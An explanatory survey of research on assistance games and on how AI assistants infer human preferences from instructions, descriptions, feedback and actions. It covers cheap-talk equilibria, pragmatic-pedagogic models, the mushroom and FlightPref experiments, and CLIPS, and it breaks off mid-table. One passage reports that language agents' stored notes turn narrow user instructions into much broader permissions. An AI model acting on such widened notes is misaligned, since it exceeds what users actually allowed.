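An assistance game gives both players the same reward. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much communication depends on that kind of agreement. In their model, a sender knows a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version in which the number $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses a number $y$. Their rewards are

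$$u_R = -(y-t)^2, \qquad u_S = -(y-t-d)^2$$

The receiver wants $y$ to match $t$, while the sender wants it to be higher by $d$, an amount that both of them know.

Suppose an employee books business trips through an assistant that serves the company. Only the employee knows the best price for each trip from the company's point of view, which can be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and the employee always wants to spend $100 more than that. If the assistant believed everything it heard, an employee whose trip should cost $500 would say $600, so complete honesty can't be an equilibrium.

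Some communication is still possible. The employee can say only whether the right price is below or above $300, and the assistant can respond by booking a trip for $150 or $650, the average of each range. An employee whose trip should cost exactly $300 would like to spend $400, which is $250 from either booking, so they have no preference between the two. Employees whose trips should cost less prefer the $150 booking and those whose trips should cost more prefer the $650 booking, so nobody gains by lying.

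Sobel and Crawford proved that, in equilibria of their model, the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the number is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands. In the business-trip example, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the disagreement, which limits how many can fit. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for different levels of disagreement. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

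| Extra amount the employee wants to spend | Number of distinct messages | Typical error in the price |
|---|---|---|
| $250 or more | 1 | $289 |
| $100 | 2 | $176 |
| $50 | 3 | $126 |
| $10 | 7 | $57 |
| $1 | 22 | $18 |
| $0 | No limit | $0 |

An assistant that serves only the traveller shares the traveller's interests, so the traveller can state the right price and the assistant can believe it. If the assistant also favours a particular airline or protects an employer's budget, the traveller has a reason to exaggerate. Less informative equilibria, including babbling, exist at every level of disagreement. When interests differ, Farrell's test doesn't help to choose among them because, according to Sobel, it rejects every equilibrium of this model.

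Under some conditions, a speaker who knows several quantities can credibly say that one is larger than another, even when no claim about the size of either would be believable. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that shows this.

### Why a solitary expert is not the best teacher

Physical actions both affect the world directly and give the assistant information, so a person may have to trade one effect against the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this trade-off to prove that acting like an expert working alone is not always a person's best strategy in an assistance game.

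Their example is a factory that makes paperclips and staples. A person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

An expert working alone makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples by making 90 staples, and to one of each by making 50 of each.

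Now suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they make two staples, those are worth 1.02 to them and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If they make one of each instead, those are worth 1 and the robot's 100 mixed items are worth 50, for a total of 51. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The same calculation shows when the person should switch. Making staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51, so the totals are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The robot's responses are still optimal after this change, so the new pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

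The theorem shows only that such games exist. In this one, teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3, because $\theta$ is rarely close enough to 0.5 for teaching to matter. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found an advantage in their grid-navigation simulations, which used 500 randomly chosen reward functions for each of two levels of difficulty. The robot always assumed it was watching an expert. An actual expert went straight to the best location and stayed there, which taught the robot little about other locations. A person who chose a path based on what the robot would infer from it also visited other good locations, and the robot performed significantly better afterwards.

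For speech, the result is almost trivial, because someone who acts as if no assistant exists has no reason to say anything to it.

Knowing the best pair of strategies is not enough to put it into practice, because the person and robot would have to coordinate on it before the person learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers can't program both players in reality, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching strategies.

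### When each side reasons about the other

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, proposed a solution based on research into how people teach. The person acts *pedagogically*, choosing actions partly for what the robot will infer from them. The robot interprets those actions *pragmatically*, which means that it assumes the person is doing this. Two equations describe the relationship:

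$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

Here $b$ is the robot's current belief and $b'$ is its belief after seeing the person's action. $Q$ is the total reward that the team can expect from this point if the person's goal is $\theta$. The first equation is the Boltzmann formula applied to the team's prospects, and the second is Bayes' rule. (In this version, the person sees the robot's action $a^R$ before choosing their own.)

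The two equations depend on each other. $Q$ includes future rewards, which depend on how well the robot will understand the person, and therefore on $b'$. But $b'$ depends on how the person chooses actions, and therefore on $Q$. A *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium* is a solution in which both equations hold at once, so the person's behaviour and the robot's interpretation are consistent with each other. RSA instead stops after a few layers of reasoning.

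Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. In one example, a person wants soup but the robot initially thinks they want salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes the person is an expert acting alone fails to work out what the wait means. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same wait, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so the person probably wants soup.

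With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| How reliably the person chooses good actions | Robot assumes a solitary expert | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

For comparison, a robot that guessed at random among the four recipes would be right a quarter of the time. The person in each pragmatic-pedagogic pair is simulated and behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts, so the right-hand column shows what is possible when that model is correct, which it may not be for real people.

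The equations can also have more than one solution. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who has a blue button and a red button and wants the robot to pick up a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for the blue object is an equilibrium, but so is pressing blue for the red object, if the robot interprets it that way. People tend to settle on the option that stands out, which game theorists call a *focal point*, but nothing in the equations favours it.

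### One round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (he is also the Fisac of the 2017 paper) identify games in which a much shorter calculation finds an optimal equilibrium. It involves four imagined players:

- **H0** is a person who works alone and ignores the robot.
- **R1** is a robot that assumes it is watching H0. It updates its belief accordingly and usually chooses the best response, with some random mistakes.
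- **H2** is a person who knows how R1 will react and chooses actions with that in mind.
- **R3** is a robot that assumes it is watching H2. This is the robot that designers would actually build.

In their example, a person and a robot build a shape together. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block and then the robot adds one. If the person wants a wide shape, both new blocks must go at the side. If they want a tall shape, one must go at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

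#### The limit on what R1 can learn

Suppose the person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. This is the only good move for the wide shape, but it is also one of two good moves for the tall shape. R1 assumes that an expert with two equally good moves picks between them at random.

More generally, let $k$ be the number of actions that are optimal for H0 under the true goal, and $m$ the number that are optimal under a rival goal. Assume that every action that is optimal for the true goal is also optimal for the rival. If the robot's starting beliefs in the two goals are $b$ and $b'$, then its belief in the true goal after seeing one of these actions approaches

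$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,b'}$$

as the assumed person becomes perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the *inference ceiling*. In the block example, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2. If R1 starts with a belief of 0.25 in the wide shape, the ceiling is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4$. R1 still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape.

The person can't prevent this. If they put their block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that they want the tall shape and places its own block at the side. Either move produces the tall shape whenever R1's starting belief in the wide one is below 1/3, so the robot is not *corrigible*, in the sense that the person has no move that would correct it.

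#### How R3 gets past the limit

H2 treats the two moves differently because R1 reacts to them differently. Suppose R1 again starts with a belief of 0.25 in the wide shape, and its rationality parameter, $\beta^R$, is 1. After a block at the side, R1 places its own block at the side about 40% of the time. After a block on top, it responds with another on top about 12% of the time. This gives H2 the following average rewards:

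| What H2 wants | Places a block at the side | Places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape does better by placing the block at the side. For someone who wants the tall shape, the two moves are equally good when working alone, but placing the block on top is better when working with R1, because R1 can then infer how to help.

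R3 can therefore interpret a block at the side as a signal for the wide shape. Its confidence depends on $\beta^H$, which measures how reliably it expects H2 to choose the better move. From a starting belief of 0.25, its belief in the wide shape rises to 0.40 at $\beta^H = 1$, 0.55 at 2, 0.86 at 5 and 0.99 at 10. R1's belief can never exceed 0.40. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, in the limit, R3 becomes certain of the right shape from any starting belief other than 0 or 1.

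This result relies on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always chose its best response, it would complete the tall shape after either move, so H2 would have no reason to prefer one and R3 would learn nothing. If R1 makes mistakes only rarely, R3 can still learn very little. With $\beta^R = 10$ and $\beta^H = 5$, R1 almost never makes a mistake, and R3's belief rises only from 0.25 to 0.29, which is lower than the 0.40 that R1 approaches. R1 exists only in R3's calculation, so a designer can avoid this problem by choosing a smaller $\beta^R$, but real people may not behave as if they were dealing with an error-prone robot.

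#### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 are an optimal pair, with no need for further layers, if the game meets two conditions in the limit where everyone is perfectly rational:

1. For every goal, the actions that are best for H2 are not best for H2 under any other goal. Each action that H2 might choose then identifies a single goal.
2. These actions cost nothing. After any of them, the team can still achieve as much as if the robot had known the goal from the beginning.

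The proof is that R3 learns the goal from H2's action, and the team loses nothing by using that action as a signal. From then on, the team can do as well as one with full information, which no pair of strategies can beat. A program can check whether a game qualifies in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions open to each player.

The block game meets both conditions, since the team can earn the full 2 points for either shape after the appropriate signal. The paperclip game doesn't, because a person with $\theta = 0.49$ has to give up 0.02 to signal their preference, and three possible actions can't identify every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

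The block-building results were calculated from the model for a wide range of starting beliefs and rationality parameters, with no human builders. The model also leaves out strange moves, such as placing a block far from the others. A real person who wants the tall shape might place a block at the side first, and R3 would then confidently help to build the wrong shape. Researchers disagree about whether it is safe to assume that people are pedagogic.

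### From blocks to sentences

Neither of these two studies uses sentences as signals. Fisac and colleagues assume that the cook can't or won't say which meal they want, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study block placements. The results of both studies apply to speech only where the same reasoning holds.

The inference ceiling does carry over. In the earlier example with three travellers, a listener who assumed that speakers pick at random among true sentences gave "cheap only" a probability of 0.75 after hearing "cheap". That is the ceiling when $k = 1$ and $m = 3$, where $k$ is the number of true sentences available to someone who wanted only a cheap flight and $m$ is the number available to someone who wanted a flight that was both cheap and fast.

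The requirement that signaling not hurt the outcome is easier to meet with speech than with blocks, because a misplaced block may spoil the structure, while a short sentence doesn't rule out any flight.

The starting point of the hierarchy does not carry over to speech, however. H0 ignores the robot, so every sentence is equally useless to H0. R1 would learn nothing from any sentence and would respond to all of them in the same way. H2 would then have no reason to prefer one sentence to another, R3 would learn nothing either, and the calculation would end in babbling. With blocks, the players get a first hint about what each move might mean from the task itself, but with speech they have to get it from the conventional meanings of words. This is why RSA starts with a literal listener instead of a silent expert.

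Starting from literal meanings still doesn't guarantee that one sentence will reveal the goal. In the same example, once "cheap and fast" carried a penalty of 1, the listener couldn't be sure of the goal after hearing "cheap", even from a perfectly rational speaker. Real preferences make this harder, since few travellers would want to spell out all eight weights from Lin and colleagues' flight game.

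## Do people give instructions or describe what they want?

A traveller who doesn't want to spell out eight weights can instead give an *instruction*, such as "Take the JetBlue flight", or a *description*, such as "I prefer JetBlue". The instruction covers the flights now on the screen, while the description expresses a preference that applies to any set of flights.

The assistant can learn a lasting preference from an instruction or a description, but to learn one from an instruction, it has to compare the chosen flight with the alternatives. Suppose the screen also showed a Delta flight that was $60 cheaper and otherwise identical. JetBlue must be worth at least $60 more to this traveller, and the assistant can use that fact next month. But if the JetBlue flight was the only nonstop, a dislike of layovers would explain the instruction equally well. The description applies directly to every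 later screen, but it doesn't settle which flight to book today if there are two JetBlue flights, or if the only one costs $400 more than the rest.

### Speaking as reward design

An engineer who writes a reward function for a robot usually has particular environments in mind, and the function may reward the wrong things elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) therefore treats the function as evidence about what the engineer wants, assuming that it leads to roughly the right behaviour in the environments the engineer considered. The engineer is like a speaker, and the robot is like a pragmatic listener. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, reverse the comparison and treat the speaker as a reward designer who uses words, choosing the sentence that will lead the listener to earn the most reward.

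They study a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which each choice stands alone. The assistant sees some options, picks one and gets its reward, and the pick has no effect on which options come next. Here the options are mushrooms, and the reward is linear:

$$r_\theta(a) = \theta^\top \phi(a)$$

The vector $\phi(a)$ has a 1 for each feature mushroom $a$ has and a 0 for each it lacks, so the reward is the sum of the values of its features. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots are worth 1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. That makes nine kinds of mushroom, from spotted green (3) to striped blue (−3). A patch holds three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches.

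A guide who knows these values can say one thing to a tourist who knows none of them. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. The number of patches the tourist will visit is the *horizon*, $H$. The guide chooses what to say by weighing the tourist's reward in the visible patch against the average reward over all possible patches:

$$U(u \mid \theta, s, H) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u \mid \theta, s) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u \mid \theta)$$

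The tourist is a literal listener. They follow an instruction to take a certain mushroom if it is there, and otherwise pick one at random. If they are told the value of one feature, they believe it and assume nothing about the other features.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). For simplicity, assume that the tourist always takes the mushroom they believe is best and breaks ties at random. A tourist told "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 here but only 0.25 in an average later patch, because two patches in three contain no spotted red mushroom. "Green is worth 2" doesn't help here because nothing is green, but 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom, and a tourist who looks for one earns 1.29 in an average later patch.

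| What the guide says | This patch | Average later patch | Score at $H=1$ | $H=2$ | $H=3$ | $H=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.64 | **0.86** | **1.16** |

The guide should give an instruction if the tourist is visiting one patch, warn about blue for two patches, and mention green for three or more.

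Sumers and colleagues ran this kind of calculation for all 84 starting patches, with a tourist who sometimes makes mistakes. With one patch to visit, instructions earned 1.75 on average, the most possible. Guides who could use either instructions or descriptions used only descriptions when there were more than two patches to visit. Guides who could only give instructions still focused on the first patch even with ten to visit, and their advice generalised poorly.

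In further simulations in *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues found that instructions are also more useful when a patch has more mushrooms, because an instruction can always single out the best one, while one fact about a colour or texture often can't. By the same reasoning, a traveller choosing among forty flights has more reason to name one than a traveller choosing among three.

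### Guessing how far ahead the speaker was thinking

A listener who knows the speaker's horizon can infer the reward from the sentence, as in the previous sections, but people don't state their horizon. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind generalised too far and did worse than one who took the words literally.

Their solution is to infer the horizon and the reward together. The listener considers every combination of the two, asks how likely each would have been to produce this sentence, and then adds up over the horizons:

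$$P(\theta \mid u, s) \propto \sum_H S_1(u \mid \theta, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(\theta)$$

In the earlier example, the JetBlue flight is also the cheapest, and the traveller is equally likely to be loyal to JetBlue or to want low fares. We can add that the traveller is equally likely to be thinking only of today or of many later bookings. The traveller can say "take that one", "I prefer JetBlue" or "I prefer cheap flights". All three get the right flight today, so a traveller who thinks only of today picks one at random and may state a false preference. A traveller who thinks ahead always states their true preference.

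| Listener's assumption | Chance of loyalty after "I prefer JetBlue" |
|---|---|
| Every traveller thinks only of today | 50% |
| Every traveller thinks ahead | 100% |
| Either is possible, so infer which | 80% |

The third listener also puts the chance that this traveller was thinking ahead at 60%. If the traveller had said "take that one", the same listener would be certain that the traveller was thinking only of today, and would leave the chance of loyalty at 50%. The form of the sentence therefore helps the listener decide how widely to apply it.

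### What people did in the mushroom game

Sumers and colleagues then tested the theory on people. They recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each participant played the guide for 28 tourists, each visiting the visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones. For each tourist, the guide chose one message from drop-down menus offering nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and never found out what the tourist did.

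Of the 2,772 messages, 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 were descriptions. As the theory predicts, participants favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. Their preference changed a lot between one patch and two, but much less between two and four, where the change was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Of the 99 participants, 93 used both kinds of message.

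The researchers gave these messages to several simulated listeners. The table shows how much each listener earned, on average, in a later patch after receiving one message. It also shows the *regret* of a learner who started from the message and then learned from its own experience. Regret is the total reward lost over 25 choices compared with always taking the best mushroom.

| Listener | Reward in an average later patch | Regret after 25 choices |
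|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more in later patches than the one that was given it, probably because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. But it also had slightly more regret. I read this as a tie, which is still a good result for inference, since a real assistant won't know the horizon.

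Inferring the horizon, rather than reading literally, raised the reward from instructions by 0.42 on average but lowered the reward from descriptions by 0.07.

The loss came from the pragmatic listener's assumption that a guide who cares only about results will exaggerate, as in the earlier game with shapes. The listener therefore gave less weight to stated values, but participants almost always told the truth. By these figures, a listener that took descriptions at face value and reasoned only about instructions would have earned about 0.98 instead of 0.94.

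The experiment also shows that a learner can choose worse mushrooms if it obeys an instruction for too long. Of the instructions, 57% named a mushroom that was not the best of the nine, usually because the best one wasn't in the patch. A literal learner told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them whenever they appeared, even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were better.

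Participants had less freedom and more information than people usually have when they speak. They chose messages from menus, could look up the exact value of every feature, and knew how many patches each tourist would visit. The buttons for the two kinds of message were labelled "Instruct Them" and "Teach Them", which may have nudged people towards the predicted pattern.

### Free text in the flight game

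In the mushroom game, an instruction only points at an option. If the JetBlue flight leaves at nine, "the JetBlue flight" and "the nine o'clock flight" would be the same message. Lin and colleagues built a model in which that choice of words matters, and tested it on messages that people had typed freely. Their speaker model mixes two motives:

$$p(u \mid \theta, s) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, s) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

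The first term gives high probability to sentences that would lead an ordinary instruction-following system to book the best flight on this screen. The second gives high probability to sentences that suit a person with these preferences, regardless of which flights are on the screen. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how nearsighted the speaker is. It is different from the $\alpha$ in the RSA formulas. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every message. Both terms use neural networks built on BERT, an early language model, and trained on the players' messages.

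The dataset, FlightPref, contains 2,568 messages from 813 games. One player received eight randomly chosen weights and acted as the customer. The other acted as the assistant. After the first message, the assistant could either book a flight from each new set of three or ask for another message. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another message lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

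Lin and colleagues tested the models on the 91 highest-scoring games, so the figures below describe pairs who communicated unusually well. After each message, they used the model's estimate of the weights to pick a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, and counted how often the pick was the one the customer would want most. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on new sets of flights |
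|---|---|
| Learns only from which flight the message refers to | 52.8% |
| Learns only from the message as a description | 57.8% |
| Uses both | 59.1% |
| Knows two of the eight weights exactly | 51.5% |
| Knows three of the eight weights exactly | 60.2% |

The combined model did significantly better than either part alone, but only 1.3 percentage points better than the description model. Most of what it learned came from treating messages as descriptions, although knowing which flight a message referred to became more useful over several rounds. Modeling what else the customer might have said also helped. Two versions that skipped this step and predicted the weights directly from the words scored 53.6% and 52.7% on validation data.

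A sentence's grammar didn't always show which reading would work better. "The cheaper the better" looks like a description, but the model that considered only the chosen flight learned much more from it. The description model did better on long messages that listed several likes and dislikes. If the system had been told which of the two models to use for each message, its accuracy would have reached 62.9%. Joint horizon inference addresses the problem of choosing between them, but Lin and colleagues used a fixed $\alpha$ and left adaptive switching to future work.

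### Praise, criticism and other feedback

People also teach by commenting on what a learner has just done. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) collected chat messages from 104 pairs playing an object-collecting game like the one in *Show or Tell?*. They sorted the messages into three forms. The last column gives the score of an artificial learner given only that form of feedback, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

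| Form | Example | Rounds that included it | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | 63% | 50.4% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | 58.2% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | 31.7% |

Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. They rarely gave instructions, whereas 43% of the messages in the mushroom game were instructions. The horizon model plausibly explains the difference, because every round had a new layout and advice about the last one was already out of date. The best set of objects to collect is also hard to describe in a short message.

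The artificial learner treats each message as a positive or negative sentiment, $\zeta$, about certain features:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^\top \theta,\ \sigma^2)$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}$ marks the features the message is about. "Good job" is about the features of everything the learner just collected, "top left would have been better" is about the features of the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" is about yellow alone. The learner then finds weights $\theta$ that best explain the sentiments. It learns more from each description than from praise, because praise spreads the credit over everything it picked up, including things it should have left alone.

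With new human teachers, a version that read messages literally achieved 34.7% of the highest possible score. A second version also assumed that a bare mention such as "pink circles" was positive, and that features the teacher didn't mention were probably not worth collecting. It scored 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. A neural network trained to directly predict the weights scored 35.0% and had trouble with negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

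### Work since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the mushroom experiment or a test of joint horizon inference on free text with current language models. The accuracy figures for FlightPref and the feedback game come from systems far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of what information people's messages contain than of how much of it a machine can now extract.

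Later work has extended parts of this research. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) used GPT-4 to read FlightPref messages and mark which of the eight features mattered to the customer. Across 20 sets of weights, a learner with this information needed fewer examples to reach an accurate estimate than one using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues used a language model to model how people give advice, so that free-form advice could be treated as Bayesian evidence in ten video games. The advice reduced risky actions and sped up key discoveries, but it was about how the games worked rather than what the adviser wanted.

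Other researchers build the reward directly from a description. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a user describes the behaviour they want, and a language model scores a learning agent against that description. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a language model turns a stated preference into reward code. Both systems design a reward without the inverse step of considering which situations the user had in mind. Kwon and colleagues found that their agents matched users' objectives well in three tasks, so the inverse step may matter little when the description fits the situations the agent will face.

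Developers of assistants that keep notes about their users again have to decide how widely to apply a sentence, and they mostly use written rules. The booking agent in *MAESTRO* (2026) stores a preference when the user freely states one, but not when the user picks from a short list the agent offered, and it stores nothing when in doubt. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a coding agent that treats "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as temporary. These rules produce a yes-or-no decision, whereas joint inference would produce a probability.

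Without such safeguards, notes can become much broader than the original request. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared instructions that users gave in a particular context with the notes that language agents wrote about them. On a breadth scale from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission), the median was 1 for the instructions and 3 for the notes. Three-quarters of the notes were at least two levels broader than the instruction. An agent that later reads only the note can't easily correct this, because it no longer has the user's words or the options the user was choosing between. TellOnce reduces the problem by requiring exact quotations from the user to support each rule it stores.

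## How should an assistant combine words with actions?

Someone walking down a corridor calls out, "Can you hold that door?" The words alone don't identify the door, but anyone who sees which way the person is walking knows they mean the one ahead. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses this request to introduce an assistant that learns from speech and behaviour together.

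Bayes' rule already covers this case. If the assistant sees the person take action $a$ in state $s$ and hears utterance $u$, its new belief is

$$P(\theta \mid u, a, s) \propto P(u \mid a, \theta, s)\,P(a \mid \theta, s)\,P(\theta)$$

The first factor is a speaker model that also accounts for what the person is doing. The second is a model of how a person with goal $\theta$ acts, such as the Boltzmann formula. If we assume that, for a given goal, people's actions don't affect what they say, the first factor becomes $P(u \mid \theta, s)$, and the assistant can multiply the likelihood of the words by the likelihood of the action.

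Suppose the corridor has an east door to the kitchen and a west door to the storeroom, with a coffee machine beside the east door. The person is equally likely to want the kitchen, the storeroom, or the coffee machine. The person asks the assistant to hold "that door" and takes a step east. The likelihoods in the second and third columns are made up.

| Goal | Chance of saying it | Chance of a step east | Belief after the words | Belief after the step | Belief after both |
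|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.8 | 49% | 47% | 85% |
| Storeroom | 0.4 | 0.1 | 49% | 6% | 11% |
| Coffee machine | 0.02 | 0.8 | 2% | 47% | 4% |

The words nearly rule out the coffee machine, because nobody needs a door held to reach it, but they don't show which door the person wants. The step makes the storeroom unlikely but fits the kitchen and the coffee machine equally well. Together, they make the kitchen clearly the most likely goal, so the assistant should hold the east door.

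### When multiplying goes wrong

The simple product can count the same evidence twice. Now suppose that both doors lead to the kitchen but only the east door leads to the storeroom. The two goals are equally likely, people who want the kitchen pick a door at random, and everyone asks for help with the door they are walking towards. Someone walks east and says, "Can you hold the east door?"

An assistant that treats the walk and the words as independent given the goal computes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the kitchen and 1 × 1 = 1 for the storeroom, so it gives the kitchen a probability of 20%. But a person who is already walking east was certain to mention the east door, whatever their goal was, so the words add no evidence about the goal and the correct probability is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. If the person repeats the request twice more, the assistant's probability for the kitchen falls to 6%, although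 the correct probability is still 33%.

Words can also depend on actions for their meaning. A driver who shouts "Stay away!" while turning the wheel relies on the turn to show what the car should stay away from. A speaker model that leaves out the turn therefore loses most of the message.

An assistant can combine words with actions in two ways. It can infer the plan that produced both, or it can interpret the words in light of the actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the first approach.

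### A person who plans for two

Their system is called *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search*, or CLIPS. It works in a version of the assistance game that includes a set of possible utterances. A goal is now a set of end states, such as "the human holds the blue gem", and each action has a cost. The assistant has to infer both the goal and the costs.

Solving this game exactly is intractable in general, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that an exact solution may assume more strategic skill than people have. They instead fix a model of how the human behaves. The human's policy then no longer depends on the assistant's, so the human becomes part of the environment, and only the goal and details such as the costs are hidden from the assistant. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a planning problem for a single agent that sees only part of the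 state.

Fern and colleagues' early model of assistance also fixed the human's behaviour, but their human never tried to communicate. In CLIPS the human works out a joint policy, $\pi$, for both players, and expects the assistant to do its share:

$$\pi(a^h, a^r \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, Q(s, a^h, a^r)\big)$$

Here $a^h$ and $a^r$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $Q$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after taking them. The minus sign makes actions with a lower $Q$ more likely. The assistant doesn't know how reliable the human is, so it considers 33 values of $\beta$.

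The human may also say part of the plan aloud. CLIPS models this in three steps:

1. It simulates the joint policy for some way ahead and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door.
2. It picks a few of these at random and writes them as a formal command, for example that the assistant should hand over a blue key.
3. A language model, given some sample translations, supplies the probability that a person would express this command in the words the assistant actually heard.

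The probability of a sentence under a given plan is the sum over all the commands it might express. The language model only scores how well the sentence matches each command, and the planner is used to infer what the human wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older models without instruction tuning, because tuning can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

#### From plans to help

The assistant then updates its belief about the goal $g$ and the policy $\pi$ together. Leaving out factors that are the same for every goal, the update is

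$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{history}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

This approach multiplies the probability of the person's words by the probability of their actions, but it conditions these probabilities on the policy and the current state instead of on the goal alone. The state includes where the person is standing, so a request about the east door is likely when they are already beside it. This lets the assistant avoid the double counting in the kitchen example.

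The formula has no factor for the assistant's own actions. The earlier paper *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) modelled an outside observer who watches a human and an assistant cooperate and can learn from what both of them do. An assistant that learned from its own actions in this way might notice that it had been standing still and conclude that the human's goal needs no help. CLIPS avoids this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, which change the world but are not evidence about the goal.

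The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, given how likely it thinks each goal is. In one test, the human asks for a red door to be unlocked when there are two. The human probably wants the blue gem but may want the green one. One door leads to both gems, while unlocking the other would put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS unlocks the door that leads to both. An alternative that picked one goal at random, according to its probability, and acted on it chose the other door 66% of the time.

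This rule scores each action as if the assistant would know the goal from the next step onwards, so the assistant never acts just to learn more and can't ask a question.

### How well CLIPS works

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in a grid world and 25 problems in a simulated household. In the grid world, the human wants one of four gems, which may be behind locked doors, and the robot can fetch keys and unlock doors. The household tasks include setting a table. For example, the human puts out three plates and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out that three of each are needed.

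Two of the comparison systems were versions of CLIPS, one using only words and the other only actions. The *literal* assistants estimated the probability of each command from the words alone, without considering the human's goal. They then sampled a command from those probabilities and carried it out in either the most efficient way or a random way. Their scores are averages over ten samples. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images, received a picture of each grid puzzle. The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the goal and choose the best help in 15 grid puzzles each.

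| Method | Probability given to true goal (grid) | Share of the best help chosen (grid) | Plan length relative to CLIPS (grid) | Probability given to true goal (household) | Plan length relative to CLIPS (household) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
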